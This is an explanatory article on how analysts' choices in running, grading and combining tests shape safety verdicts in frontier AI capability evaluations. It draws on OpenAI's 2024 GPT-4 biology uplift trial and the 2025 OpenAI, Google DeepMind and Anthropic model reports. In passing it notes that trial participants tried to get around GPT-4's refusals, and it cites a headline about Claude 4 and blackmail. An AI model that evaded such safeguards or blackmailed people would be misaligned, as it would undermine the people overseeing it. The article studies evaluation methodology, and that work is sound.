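# Researcher degrees of freedom in interpreting frontier AI evaluation results

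## How test runs become a safety judgement

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices people make in running, analysing and reporting a study that can change its conclusion. Psychologists coined the phrase for their own experiments, but evaluations of frontier AI models involve the same sort of choices. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems, built by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, these companies test it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and helping with biological weapons. They have also published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. With each new model, the company publishes a model report (or system card) that describes its tests and states whether the model has crossed a threshold.

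Tests produce numbers, and someone has to decide whether those numbers mean a model has crossed a safety threshold. Few settled conventions exist for making that decision. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluations hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. Evaluators therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and they often work for the company that wants to release the model.

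### From a task to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual sequence. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks to estimate whether it could, try to get the model to do those tasks, and trigger some action if it succeeds. Developers seldom state the assumption behind this sequence, which is that if evaluators cannot get the model to perform well, it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy.

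Suppose a developer has said that it will tighten its safeguards once a model can break into a small company's network without help. The evaluators can't attack a real company, so they build 40 practice networks. This is already a major choice because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if nobody could do the real task without being able to do the proxy. If a model could get into real networks by a route that the practice networks lack, its failure to break into the practice networks is little evidence of safety.

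The next choice is the harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it act. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. According to a post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks independently, switching the harness alone changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on this benchmark by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. The harness is one part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Another part is access to a suitable version of the model. A model with safety training may refuse to carry out attacks, and a refusal looks like a failure unless someone separates the two. This is one reason to give evaluators a version without that training.

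Technical faults can distort the results when evaluators run a test. OpenAI once reported results on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting models for others cut answers short or returned empty ones. One host never received the setting for how long a model should reason, so three levels of effort gave the same performance. Faults mostly lower scores, though some raise them, as when a model with web access finds the answers online. If a fault lowers a model's score on an ordinary benchmark, the developer will complain. On a test for hacking, a crashed run that counts as a failure makes the model look safer. People who run benchmarks often check their set-up by trying to reproduce a published score. The first test of a new danger has no published score to reproduce, so the evaluators have to decide for themselves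 when they have tried hard enough.

A simple script, a suite of software tests, or a second AI model may grade the runs, and the choice of grading model can noticeably shift the score. The evaluators then combine the runs into one figure, which can vary through sampling noise alone. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an openly available OpenAI model, on the 198 science questions of the GPQA-Diamond benchmark under various prompts and settings, and the averages ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeating the test with nothing changed produced a similar spread, so noise could put the model on either side of a 77% threshold. The margin of error also depends on the statistical method. Using data from 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST found that one family of statistical models often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

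Evaluators still need a baseline for the final figure, such as human experts or the previous model, and a decision rule for what counts as crossing the threshold. The table separates the choices they can settle before the first run from those they can still change after seeing the results.

| Step | Before the first run | After seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which threats to cover, which proxies to build | Dropping tasks that look broken or leaked |
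| Harness | Prompt, tools, computing budget | Repairing or improving it and running again |
| Runs | Number of attempts per task | Excluding crashes or suspected cheating, adding attempts |
| Grading | Answer key, script or grading model | Regrading disputed answers |
| Aggregate score | Average, or best of several attempts | Which subset or summary to put first |
| Baseline | Experts, people with only the internet, the previous model | Which comparison to stress |
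| Threshold | Its wording | How to read vague wording against a borderline score |
| Decision | The rule, if there is one | How far expert judgement may override the score |

Choices in the middle column can still be bad, or convenient for the developer, who can pick hard tasks, for example. But the developer cannot fit those choices to a result that does not exist yet, whereas every choice in the right-hand column can be made in response to the score. Many of those later choices are good practice, and an evaluator who notices a broken tool should repair it. The problem arises if evaluators look for cheating when a score is surprisingly high but don't look for broken tools when it is comfortingly low.

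### False alarms and missed dangers

Suppose the previous model breaks into a practice network in half of its runs, and the new model succeeds in 15 of 20 runs on the same network. If the new model were no better than the old one, it would still succeed 15 or more times by chance about 2% of the time. That 2% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. Fourteen successes would give a p-value of 5.8%, just above that threshold.

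The p-value is easy to misstate as the probability that a result is due to chance. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), an *American Scientist* article by two statisticians who have written often about such errors, gives such a definition in its second sentence. Gelman (2014) disowned the definition in *I didn't say that! Part 2* and pointed readers to the manuscript as it was before the magazine edited it.

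A false positive is a significant result where no difference exists. A false negative is a non-significant result where a difference does exist. Suppose the new model really has improved and now succeeds 70% of the time. In 20 runs, it will reach the required 15 successes only 42% of the time, so the test has a statistical power of 42% and a false negative rate of 58%. With 100 runs, the power rises to about 99%. A model report would describe a false negative as "no significant improvement over the previous model", which is accurate but falsely reassuring. The 5% convention limits false positives but not false negatives, which are more likely when the budget allows fewer runs.

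### Where the idea comes from

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that the 5% significance limit gives little protection against false positives when researchers choose their analysis as they go. To demonstrate this, the researchers had twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then give their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles came out nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 4%. The participants were real and the statistics legitimate, but the write-up left out the choices that produced this impossible result.

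They then simulated 15,000 samples of random data with no effect in them, so that every significant result had to be a false positive. Four ordinary choices each raised the rate above 5%:

- testing two related outcomes and their average: 9.5%
- adding ten observations per group if the first 20 showed nothing: 7.7%
- controlling for gender, or letting the effect differ by gender: 11.7%
- running three conditions and choosing which to compare: 12.6%

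A researcher who used all four kinds of flexibility got at least one significant result in 60.7% of samples. The choices compound because any option for one can be combined with any option for the others. Three ways to treat the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways to handle gender and four comparisons would make 72 possible analyses.

The 61% figure became famous. According to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), many later articles quoted the paper that reported it as a sign that a large share of published psychology is false. The simulation cannot show that, because it gives the error rate for someone who exploits all four choices, not how many people do.

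Simmons and colleagues assumed that most researchers strive for honesty, but readers still heard an accusation. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes the problem without accusing anyone. Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about what to exclude, how to code it and what to compare. In a preregistered study, researchers record their plan beforehand, so φ is fixed before y exists. Researchers who are fishing compute the test under many versions of φ and report the best. The intermediate case is T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs a single analysis but would have run a different one had the data come out differently. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do this. When told that they have a multiple-comparisons problem, these researchers truthfully reply that they made only one comparison. They still have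 the problem, because a p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, and with other data they would have run a different analysis.

One of their cases has a close parallel in AI testing. Researchers who linked men's arm size to their views on redistribution found no significant effect in their American sample using the full questionnaire. The effect became significant after they removed two items that correlated poorly with the rest. That was a respectable reason to drop them, but the researchers might not have inspected the items so closely if the effect had been there at the start. The same concern applies when an evaluator discards two "faulty" tasks after a model has solved them, or keeps two faulty tasks that the model failed. Calling this data cleaning doesn't resolve the concern. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices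 in analysis*, sees little difference between the two kinds of choice.

Gelman and Loken acknowledge that forking paths would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error. The analyst's choices matter when a model is near the threshold, but a model that fails every task under every harness is probably below it whatever the analyst prefers.

### When the hoped-for result is nothing

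A psychologist usually hopes to find an effect, while a developer with a finished model and a launch date hopes to find no dangerous capability. These hopes can bias their analyses in the same way, but the usual safeguards now favour the result the developer wants. Small samples and noisy measurements make it harder to publish a discovery, so a scientist has some reason to avoid them, but they make it easier to report that an effect is absent. Fitzgerald writes in a discussion paper for the Institute for Replication that statistical power is "bad" for an economist who wants to show that no relationship exists, since more of it lowers the chance of finding nothing significant.

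Having several analyses to choose from also raises the chance of false reassurance. Suppose a model is above a threshold, and any one reasonable analysis has a 30% chance of placing it below. With a single analysis fixed in advance, the chance of false reassurance is 30%. With four independent analyses, the chance that all four correctly place the model above the threshold is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one places it below is 76%.

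Real analyses are not independent because they share the same runs, so a model that was unlucky in one analysis was probably unlucky in the others. The true figure is therefore lower than 76%, and could be as low as 30% if the four analyses always agree. The psychology simulation suggests that sharing data reduces the problem but leaves much of it. Its three tests on related outcomes produced a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14% for three independent tests.

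A decision rule can make false reassurance less likely. If the developer must treat the model as dangerous whenever any of the four analyses places it above the line, false reassurance requires all four to be wrong at once, which for independent analyses happens less than 1% of the time. The rule also produces more false alarms about models that really are below the line. Statistics cannot settle which error is worse, because that is a judgement about harm.

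Researchers who hope for null results appear to report too many of them, and the best evidence comes from routine checks in scientific papers. Experimenters who assign animals to two groups at random often test whether the groups differed beforehand, say in body size, and hope they did not. Chance alone should make 5% of such tests significant. In *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019) followed a preregistered plan to collect 510 of these tests from 250 articles in three behavioural ecology journals. Only four articles, or 1.6%, reported any significant difference, where 5% would have meant 12 or 13. They also looked for signs of "reverse P-hacking", their term for adjusting data or analysis until an unwelcome difference disappears. They expected it to leave a cluster of p-values just above 5%, but did not find one. They thought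 the simplest explanation was that researchers left unwelcome tests out of their papers, though they could not rule out reverse P-hacking.

Economists have since found the same shortage in larger samples. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, studied placebo tests, in which an author looks for an effect where none should exist and takes its absence as support for the method. Across 377 papers, 3.10% of these tests were significant, against an expected 5%, and in at least 98.9% of the papers the authors concluded that the tests supported their design. Snyder and Zhuo (2023), in *Examining Selection Pressures in the Publication Process*, gathered nearly 30,000 tests that authors hope to pass. For checks on random assignment, they estimate that at least 30% of the significant results are missing from published papers. Outside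 randomised trials, authors dismissed about half of the significant results they reported, either counting them as passes or blaming chance, although Snyder and Zhuo estimate that at least 40% of such results pointed to a real flaw.

The motive to find a null result carries over to AI evaluations, although none of these researchers were testing AI models and a missing balance check in an ecology paper harms almost nobody. Careful researchers who wanted null results reported too many of them, even in peer-reviewed journals. Where there is enough evidence to guess how, they seem to have relied more on omission than on clever analysis, and omission is about the hardest thing for the reader of a model report to detect.

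Developers also have the opposite motive, because high scores sell models, and their choice of interface can raise a score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its own newer interface, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Epoch AI warns that tailoring a harness to each model risks tuning it to the test. The motive does not always distort scores. On GPQA-Diamond, developers' published scores match those from independent runs. Programming skill is both a selling point and a large part of hacking, so outsiders can check whether a company tested the two in the same way. If it ran its programming benchmark with a custom harness and many attempts, but its hacking test with a plain harness and one attempt, a low hacking score is weak evidence that the model cannot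 hack.

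## Correcting for many statistical tests in OpenAI's 2024 biology study

A statistical safeguard against false positives can hide a danger in a safety test. In an early example from January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of whether GPT-4, then its most capable model, helped people find information about making biological weapons. On average, people with the model gave more accurate answers than people without it. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in its main analysis, but acknowledged in a footnote that a simpler analysis would have found one.

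### The trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 experts with biology doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group only the internet and the other half the internet plus GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), making four arms of 25 people. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote five research tasks, and each participant did all five alone. The graders could not see which answers came from people with GPT-4.

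OpenAI measured five outcomes on each task: accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken, and how hard the participant found it. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. The gains for students were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI saw no clear trend in the other three.

Experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. A text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', so the safeguards may partly explain the students' smaller gain. The gains in both groups could have been smaller because the model had no browsing or data-analysis tools and because using it was optional, and some people in the GPT-4 arms never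 did. OpenAI defended making it optional by arguing that a real attacker might also wrongly dismiss the model. The five-hour time limit probably mattered less, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish.

### How the correction raised the bar

OpenAI compared the arms on every outcome, for every task, in both groups. If it tested all the combinations, it ran 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 tests. Even if GPT-4 makes no difference, the risk of a false positive grows with every test. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* gives the chance of at least one false positive in c independent tests as 1 − 0.95ᶜ, which is 40% for 10 tests and 92% for 50.

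The simplest defence is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Etymologia* (2015) gives the example of a study with five comparisons, each of which must reach a p-value of 0.01 instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole set at or below 5%. OpenAI did not state how many tests it corrected for, but 50 tests would lower the required p-value to 0.001.

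A stricter standard for finding an effect makes it easier to miss a real one. Suppose GPT-4 raises scores by half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The table shows the power of one test with 25 people per arm, depending on how many tests the analyst corrects for. It assumes a one-sided t-test, as OpenAI used, which compares two averages and can detect only a gain.

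| Tests corrected for | What they could cover | Required p-value | Power of each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total accuracy in one group | 0.05 | 54% |
| 2 | Total accuracy for experts and for students | 0.025 | 41% |
| 5 | Accuracy on each task in one group | 0.01 | 27% |
| 10 | Accuracy on each task in both groups | 0.005 | 19% |
| 50 | Every outcome, task and group | 0.001 | 8% |

Every row is a defensible analysis of the same experiment. In the last row, any given test would miss a medium effect 92% of the time. For a single test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at that row's significance level, GPT-4 would have to raise scores by about 1.2 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a medium effect, OpenAI would have needed about 125 people per arm. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample was large enough to detect only very large effects.

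The 8% is the power of each test, and a model that helps with several tasks has several chances to produce a significant result. With five independent tests at 8% power each, the chance that at least one is significant is 34%. But splitting accuracy into five tests wastes statistical power, because averaging a person's five scores would cancel some of the luck in each. If scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3, and GPT-4 raises each by half a standard deviation, the average rises by about three-quarters of its own standard deviation. One uncorrected test of that average would have 84% power.

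The correction is also stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling*, a guide to statistical comparisons, explains that Bonferroni ignores correlation between tests. In OpenAI's trial, the same people did all the tasks, and an accurate answer is likely to be a fairly complete one. The trial was also small, with 25 people per arm. *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)*, a genetics paper, concluded that the correction may do little harm with tens of thousands of people but becomes overly conservative when cases are scarce.

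The participants' ratings of difficulty provide little evidence about whether GPT-4 gave them dangerous information, yet testing those ratings for five tasks and two groups adds ten tests. Each extra test makes it harder for a gain in accuracy to count as significant. A developer therefore has an odd incentive to add outcomes, which can make its trial look more thorough while making it less likely to detect a risk. Nothing suggests that OpenAI added outcomes for this reason.

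The footnote shows that the choice of analysis affected whether the result was significant. If OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, the difference "would be statistically significant". The footnote does not give a p-value or specify whether the difference was among the experts, the students or all 100 participants, so readers can't tell from it whether the result would have been significant under a milder correction, such as the 0.025 level for two tests.

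### Counting only the high scores

OpenAI also asked whether GPT-4 helped more people reach a worrying level of accuracy, which an average cannot show. It set that level at 8 out of 10 and counted how many people in each group reached it on each task. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

An appendix reports results for other cut-offs. With a cut-off of 7, as with 8, more experts reached the level with GPT-4, but the difference was not significant for individual tasks or for each person's total number of high scores. OpenAI nevertheless described the effects on those totals as "moderately large". At 9 and 10, only one task had enough people reach the level for a useful comparison.

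Reporting several cut-offs was good practice, because it showed readers that OpenAI's conclusion did not depend on choosing 8 over 7. But any cut-off discards information. At a cut-off of 8, a rise from 7 to 8 with the model's help counts as a success, while a rise from 3 to 7 counts as no change. With only 25 people per arm, losing this information makes a real difference easier to miss. If one person reached the cut-off without GPT-4, six would have to reach it with GPT-4 for a one-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, to give a p-value below 0.05, even before correcting for multiple tests.

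### Gary Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI had misanalysed its data and under-reported the risk. In his view, the Bonferroni correction suits studies in which researchers test many unrelated ideas and announce whichever one works. He thought OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate, and should have answered it with a single test. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking and guessed that the mistake was inadvertent.

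He is right about the most useful test. Accuracy is the first outcome OpenAI lists, the subject of its headline finding, and the only outcome in its analysis of high scores. A single test of total accuracy would also have had far more power than dozens of separate tests. If the purpose is to warn of danger, the fact that OpenAI also timed the participants is little reason to make that test stricter.

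But Marcus chose his test after seeing the results, and OpenAI's write-up does not name a primary outcome. Gelman and Loken described this as the problem of forking paths. If completeness had shown the larger gain, a critic could have called that the obvious test. Marcus's objection would be much stronger if OpenAI had preregistered total accuracy as its main outcome and then corrected for 50 tests anyway. The uncorrected result is good evidence that GPT-4 might help, but it does not establish that GPT-4 helps.

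Marcus supported his case with a coin-flip argument. On each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it. Five coins all land tails 3.1% of the time (1 in 32), so he considered the pattern significant "even by that crude measure". The calculation requires the five comparisons to be independent, but the same 50 experts did all the tasks. If the random draw happened to put a few stronger experts in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to do better on every task, even if the model were useless.

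The error grows with the correlation between a person's scores on different tasks. If the differences follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance of five results in GPT-4's favour from 3.1% to about 5.3%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 17%. Marcus could also have made the argument about the students if they had shown the same pattern. Even if the tasks were independent, the chance that at least one of the two groups would show it is about 6%.

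Marcus also noted that experts were four times more likely to succeed on one task with GPT-4. This is less alarming than it looks because it rests on few successes: four of 25 experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with the model, compared with one of 25 without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour would still arise about 17% of the time under Fisher's exact test. OpenAI used Barnard's test, which usually gives a somewhat lower probability for such small counts, and also found no significant difference. Marcus picked this task out of five, which weakens the evidence further.

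He also quoted an unnamed colleague who predicted that an analysis combining all five outcomes would "almost certainly" show a massively significant effect. The colleague based this on nine of the ten comparisons going the same way, which again treats overlapping comparisons as separate. Marcus did not report running the analysis, although OpenAI says its appendix includes raw data.

His proposal for a follow-up was better than these arguments. He wanted a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test without the Bonferroni correction. Preregistering one test would avoid both OpenAI's problem of running too many tests and his own problem of choosing one after seeing the results.

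### What OpenAI claimed

Marcus complained that OpenAI had reported neither its test nor its p-value. The study's appendix, at least in its current form, does name the tests. It also reports that OpenAI got the same answer when it repeated the analysis with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of scores instead of their averages. Some of OpenAI's choices made a gain easier to find. It used a one-sided test, which needs less evidence for a gain than the more common two-sided test, and it gave the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not hold back dangerous answers. Much of Marcus's criticism depended on a footnote that OpenAI itself had included.

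OpenAI also did not claim to have shown that GPT-4 was harmless. It called the uplift too small to be conclusive and wrote that access to the research version "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It warned that statistical methods usually aim to limit false positives and prevent p-hacking, but that in a test of dangerous abilities a false negative could be far more harmful. This warning is the best argument against OpenAI's own use of the Bonferroni correction. OpenAI reported the corrected result in the main text and the warning further down.

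OpenAI was less careful in its summary, which said that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". "At most" sets an upper limit, and a non-significant result does not establish one. Suppose the experts' gain of 0.88 points out of ten would have been only just significant in a single test. The matching 90% confidence interval, a range of true gains compatible with the data, would then run from zero to about 1.8 points, and few people would call a gain of 1.8 points mild. To justify "at most", OpenAI would have had to define a mild gain and show that the upper end of the interval fell below it. That would have been hard because, as OpenAI admitted, nobody yet knew how large a gain would be dangerous.

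### How the result was passed on

News reports mostly repeated the reassurance but left out the uncertainty. A typical headline was Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons*, and *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, described the additional risk as "negligible". However, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) reported a suspicion that OpenAI wanted to calm policymakers.

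Writers who noticed the footnote tended to overstate it. The Verge's *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* reported that GPT-4 gave all participants a statistically significant advantage in total accuracy, but left out that this held only without a correction. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the results would have been significant without the correction, although the footnote's claim covers only total accuracy.

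A second study gives weak support to the reassuring reading. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the US research institute RAND, compared attack plans from eight teams that had an AI model and the internet with plans from four teams that had only the internet. Expert judges scored the AI-assisted plans 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale (p = 0.64). The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because it had only 12 teams and their make-up probably mattered far more than their access to a model.

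By December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* had listed both studies in a table as finding "No statistically significant uplift". This is accurate, but it gives the same label to a small estimated loss and to a gain that would have been significant in a simpler analysis. Someone reading only the table could not tell that one of the studies had found signs of danger.

The trial can't establish what current models can do, because it tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Later trials have tested newer systems, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its next models to reach its high-risk class for biology. RAND has since published a view opposite to the one in its 2024 study. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that newer models raise the risk and that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of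 security.

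## Combining dozens of tests into one verdict in the model reports of 2025

OpenAI's 2024 trial produced only one kind of evidence about one model, and the analysts still had to decide how to count their tests. The problem is larger in model reports, where a company has to combine multiple-choice exams, hacking challenges and expert reviews, each with its own units and baselines, into a single judgment about whether the model crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published such reports in spring 2025. They gave many scores but seldom stated the rule they used to reach a verdict from them.

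### What the three companies reported

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* covers two models released in April 2025. OpenAI calls its threshold for stronger safeguards "High". In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The table lists OpenAI's four biology tests and two hacking tests.

| Test | Result | Comparison or comment from OpenAI |
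|---|---|---|
| Long answers on five stages of making a biological weapon | Above 20% at every stage, for versions trained not to refuse | "Reaching saturation" |
| 350 virology questions, some with images | All models above the human average | Human average 40% |
| 108 open-ended questions on repairing laboratory protocols | All versions below the expert consensus, all but one below the median expert | Consensus 54%, median 42% |
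| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Both models below the expert consensus but above the 80th-percentile expert | Consensus 80%, 80th percentile 63% |
| Over 100 hacking challenges, 12 attempts at each | o3 solved 89% at high-school level, 68% at college level and 59% at professional level | Higher than earlier models |
| Attacks on two simulated networks | No success alone or with hints, frequent success with part of the solution code | Not a high risk |

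OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided that neither model had reached High. On biology, OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices". On hacking, it wrote that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" at the professional challenges. It didn't say how close to the threshold "on the cusp" was, or what score above 59% would have been sufficient. It mentioned comparing the hacking scores with thresholds in its safety framework, but didn't give figures for those thresholds.

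The choice of baseline affects how worrying some of these results look. On the tacit-knowledge test, which covers know-how that specialists rarely write down, both models outscored about four in five individual experts but not the expert consensus. OpenAI reported both comparisons without saying which mattered for the threshold.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and sets alert thresholds well below them so that a warning should come before a model is dangerous. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covers the March and May versions of the model. The March version beat earlier Gemini models on six sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry, and experts judged its answers to open-ended questions. The company concluded that no Gemini model "consistently or completely enables progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon.

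Google DeepMind used the multiple-choice questions because they test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. Low scores are therefore reassuring, but high ones leave it unclear whether the model could help an attacker. As scores rose, the verdict came to depend on how experts interpreted the open-ended answers, for which Google published no scores.

In hacking, the March version solved 1 of 13 hard challenges in an older set and 4 of 12 in a new one. These results reached the alert threshold for help with serious cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind responded with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. The company judged the model to be below the critical level because the model "still struggles with most of our hard challenges". It gave no number for either threshold. Twelve challenges are also too few to establish "most", because if they are a random sample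 of hard challenges, 4 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate from 14% to 61%.

For the May version, the company repeated only some of the hacking tests. Elsewhere it reasoned that the March version had not reached an alert threshold, so a slightly later version was unlikely to reach a critical level. The company therefore also used its unpublished alert thresholds to decide which tests it could skip.

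Anthropic ran the largest set of biology tests. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes ten kinds of test, from virology questions to attempts to evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The company had to decide whether the models needed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it designed for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction.

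One of the ten tests was a controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies. *Claude 4*, an online primer, gives an average score of 63% for people using Opus 4 and 25% for people with only the internet, an uplift of 2.53 times. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70 times. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the limit of acceptable risk. Opus 4 was below the limit, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" that the company could not rule out the danger.

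The other results were mixed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reported that expert testers found Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but both models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. On some computational biology tasks, Opus 4 did about as well as the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 with the weaker ASL-2 protections. If Anthropic had averaged the ten tests or taken a majority vote, it might have released Opus 4 with the weaker protections too.

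### Strong scores and safe verdicts

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that these reports mostly failed to support the companies' claims of safety. Many of the scores looked strong, and the companies did not explain why they concluded that models with such scores lacked dangerous abilities, or what scores would have changed their minds. He also thought weak elicitation had lowered the scores, so the models were probably more capable than they looked.

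Anthropic's hacking tests were one of Stein-Perlman's examples. Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, where Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. On three larger simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had done better overall than Sonnet 3.7, which had already succeeded on two of the three. Anthropic concluded that the model was not dangerous, but Stein-Perlman could not tell how it reached that conclusion. He also objected to Anthropic's repeated observation that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, since a model can be weaker than a dangerous model and still be dangerous.

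He also noticed that Anthropic seemed to have changed what it counted as evidence. It had written earlier that Sonnet 3.7 scored so high on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, that the benchmark could no longer rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it said the new models were below the LAB-Bench threshold and did not mention its earlier judgement. This is a forking path of the kind Gelman and Loken described. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, but a reader can't tell whether it would have made the same change if the new scores had been higher.

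Stein-Perlman overstated his case against OpenAI. He wrote that its models matched or beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests. But on the protocol questions, every version scored below the expert consensus, and all but one scored below the median expert. Someone who considered that test the most realistic could reasonably conclude that the models weren't yet dangerous. OpenAI did not say that this was its reasoning, so the company and a critic could draw opposite conclusions from the same four results without breaking a stated rule.

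### How the decision rule fixes the verdict

The rule a company uses to combine test results can determine its verdict on a model. Suppose the company runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model is safe and an 80% chance of detecting a real danger. If any one test can trigger the safeguards, a safe model will trigger them 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If all 20 must agree, the company will catch a dangerous model only 1.2% of the time (0.8²⁰).

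Real tests are not independent, because they use the same model and often the same harness, and they draw on overlapping skills. A broken tool or a badly worded prompt can lower many scores at once. The table shows the effect of this dependence if the errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 between any two tests.

| Rule | False alarms, independent tests | Dangers caught, independent tests | False alarms, correlated tests | Dangers caught, correlated tests |
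|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 20 | 64% | Over 99.9% | 34% | 99.7% |
| At least 5 of 20 | 0.3% | Over 99.9% | 7% | 97% |
| All 20 | Under 0.1% | 1.2% | Under 0.1% | 28% |

Correlation between tests makes the error rates of both extreme rules less extreme, but it also means that a long list of tests provides less evidence. Requiring five warnings out of 20 is almost perfect when the tests are independent, but when they are correlated, the same rule misses 3% of dangerous models and falsely flags 7% of safe ones. If 20 reassuring results all come from one faulty harness, they may provide little more evidence than a single result.

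The best rule also depends on how the harm would happen. A hacker needs only one way into a network, so a high score on one realistic kind of attack should be enough to cause concern. Someone making a biological weapon has to complete every stage, so a stage where the model gives no help could be a real barrier, provided the person can't get that help elsewhere. Google DeepMind's biology verdict fits the second pattern because it required the model to help "consistently or completely" through the bottlenecks. But under such a rule, errors in judging each stage accumulate. If reviewers recognise real help at each of five stages 80% of the time, independently, they will recognise it at all five only 33% of the time.

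Anthropic reversed the burden of proof for Opus 4, applying ASL-3 because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Under this precautionary standard, a few worrying results can outweigh several reassuring ones.

### Keeping more of the warnings

Some corrections for multiple tests are less strict than Bonferroni. Suppose five tests compare a new model with an older one that everyone agrees is safe, and they give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2. Under Bonferroni, only the first counts as a warning.

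The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets the limit for each at its rank divided by the number of tests, times 5%. With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and keeps it along with every smaller one. The fourth p-value, 0.03, is within its limit of 0.04, but the fifth, 0.2, is above 0.05, so the analyst keeps four warnings.

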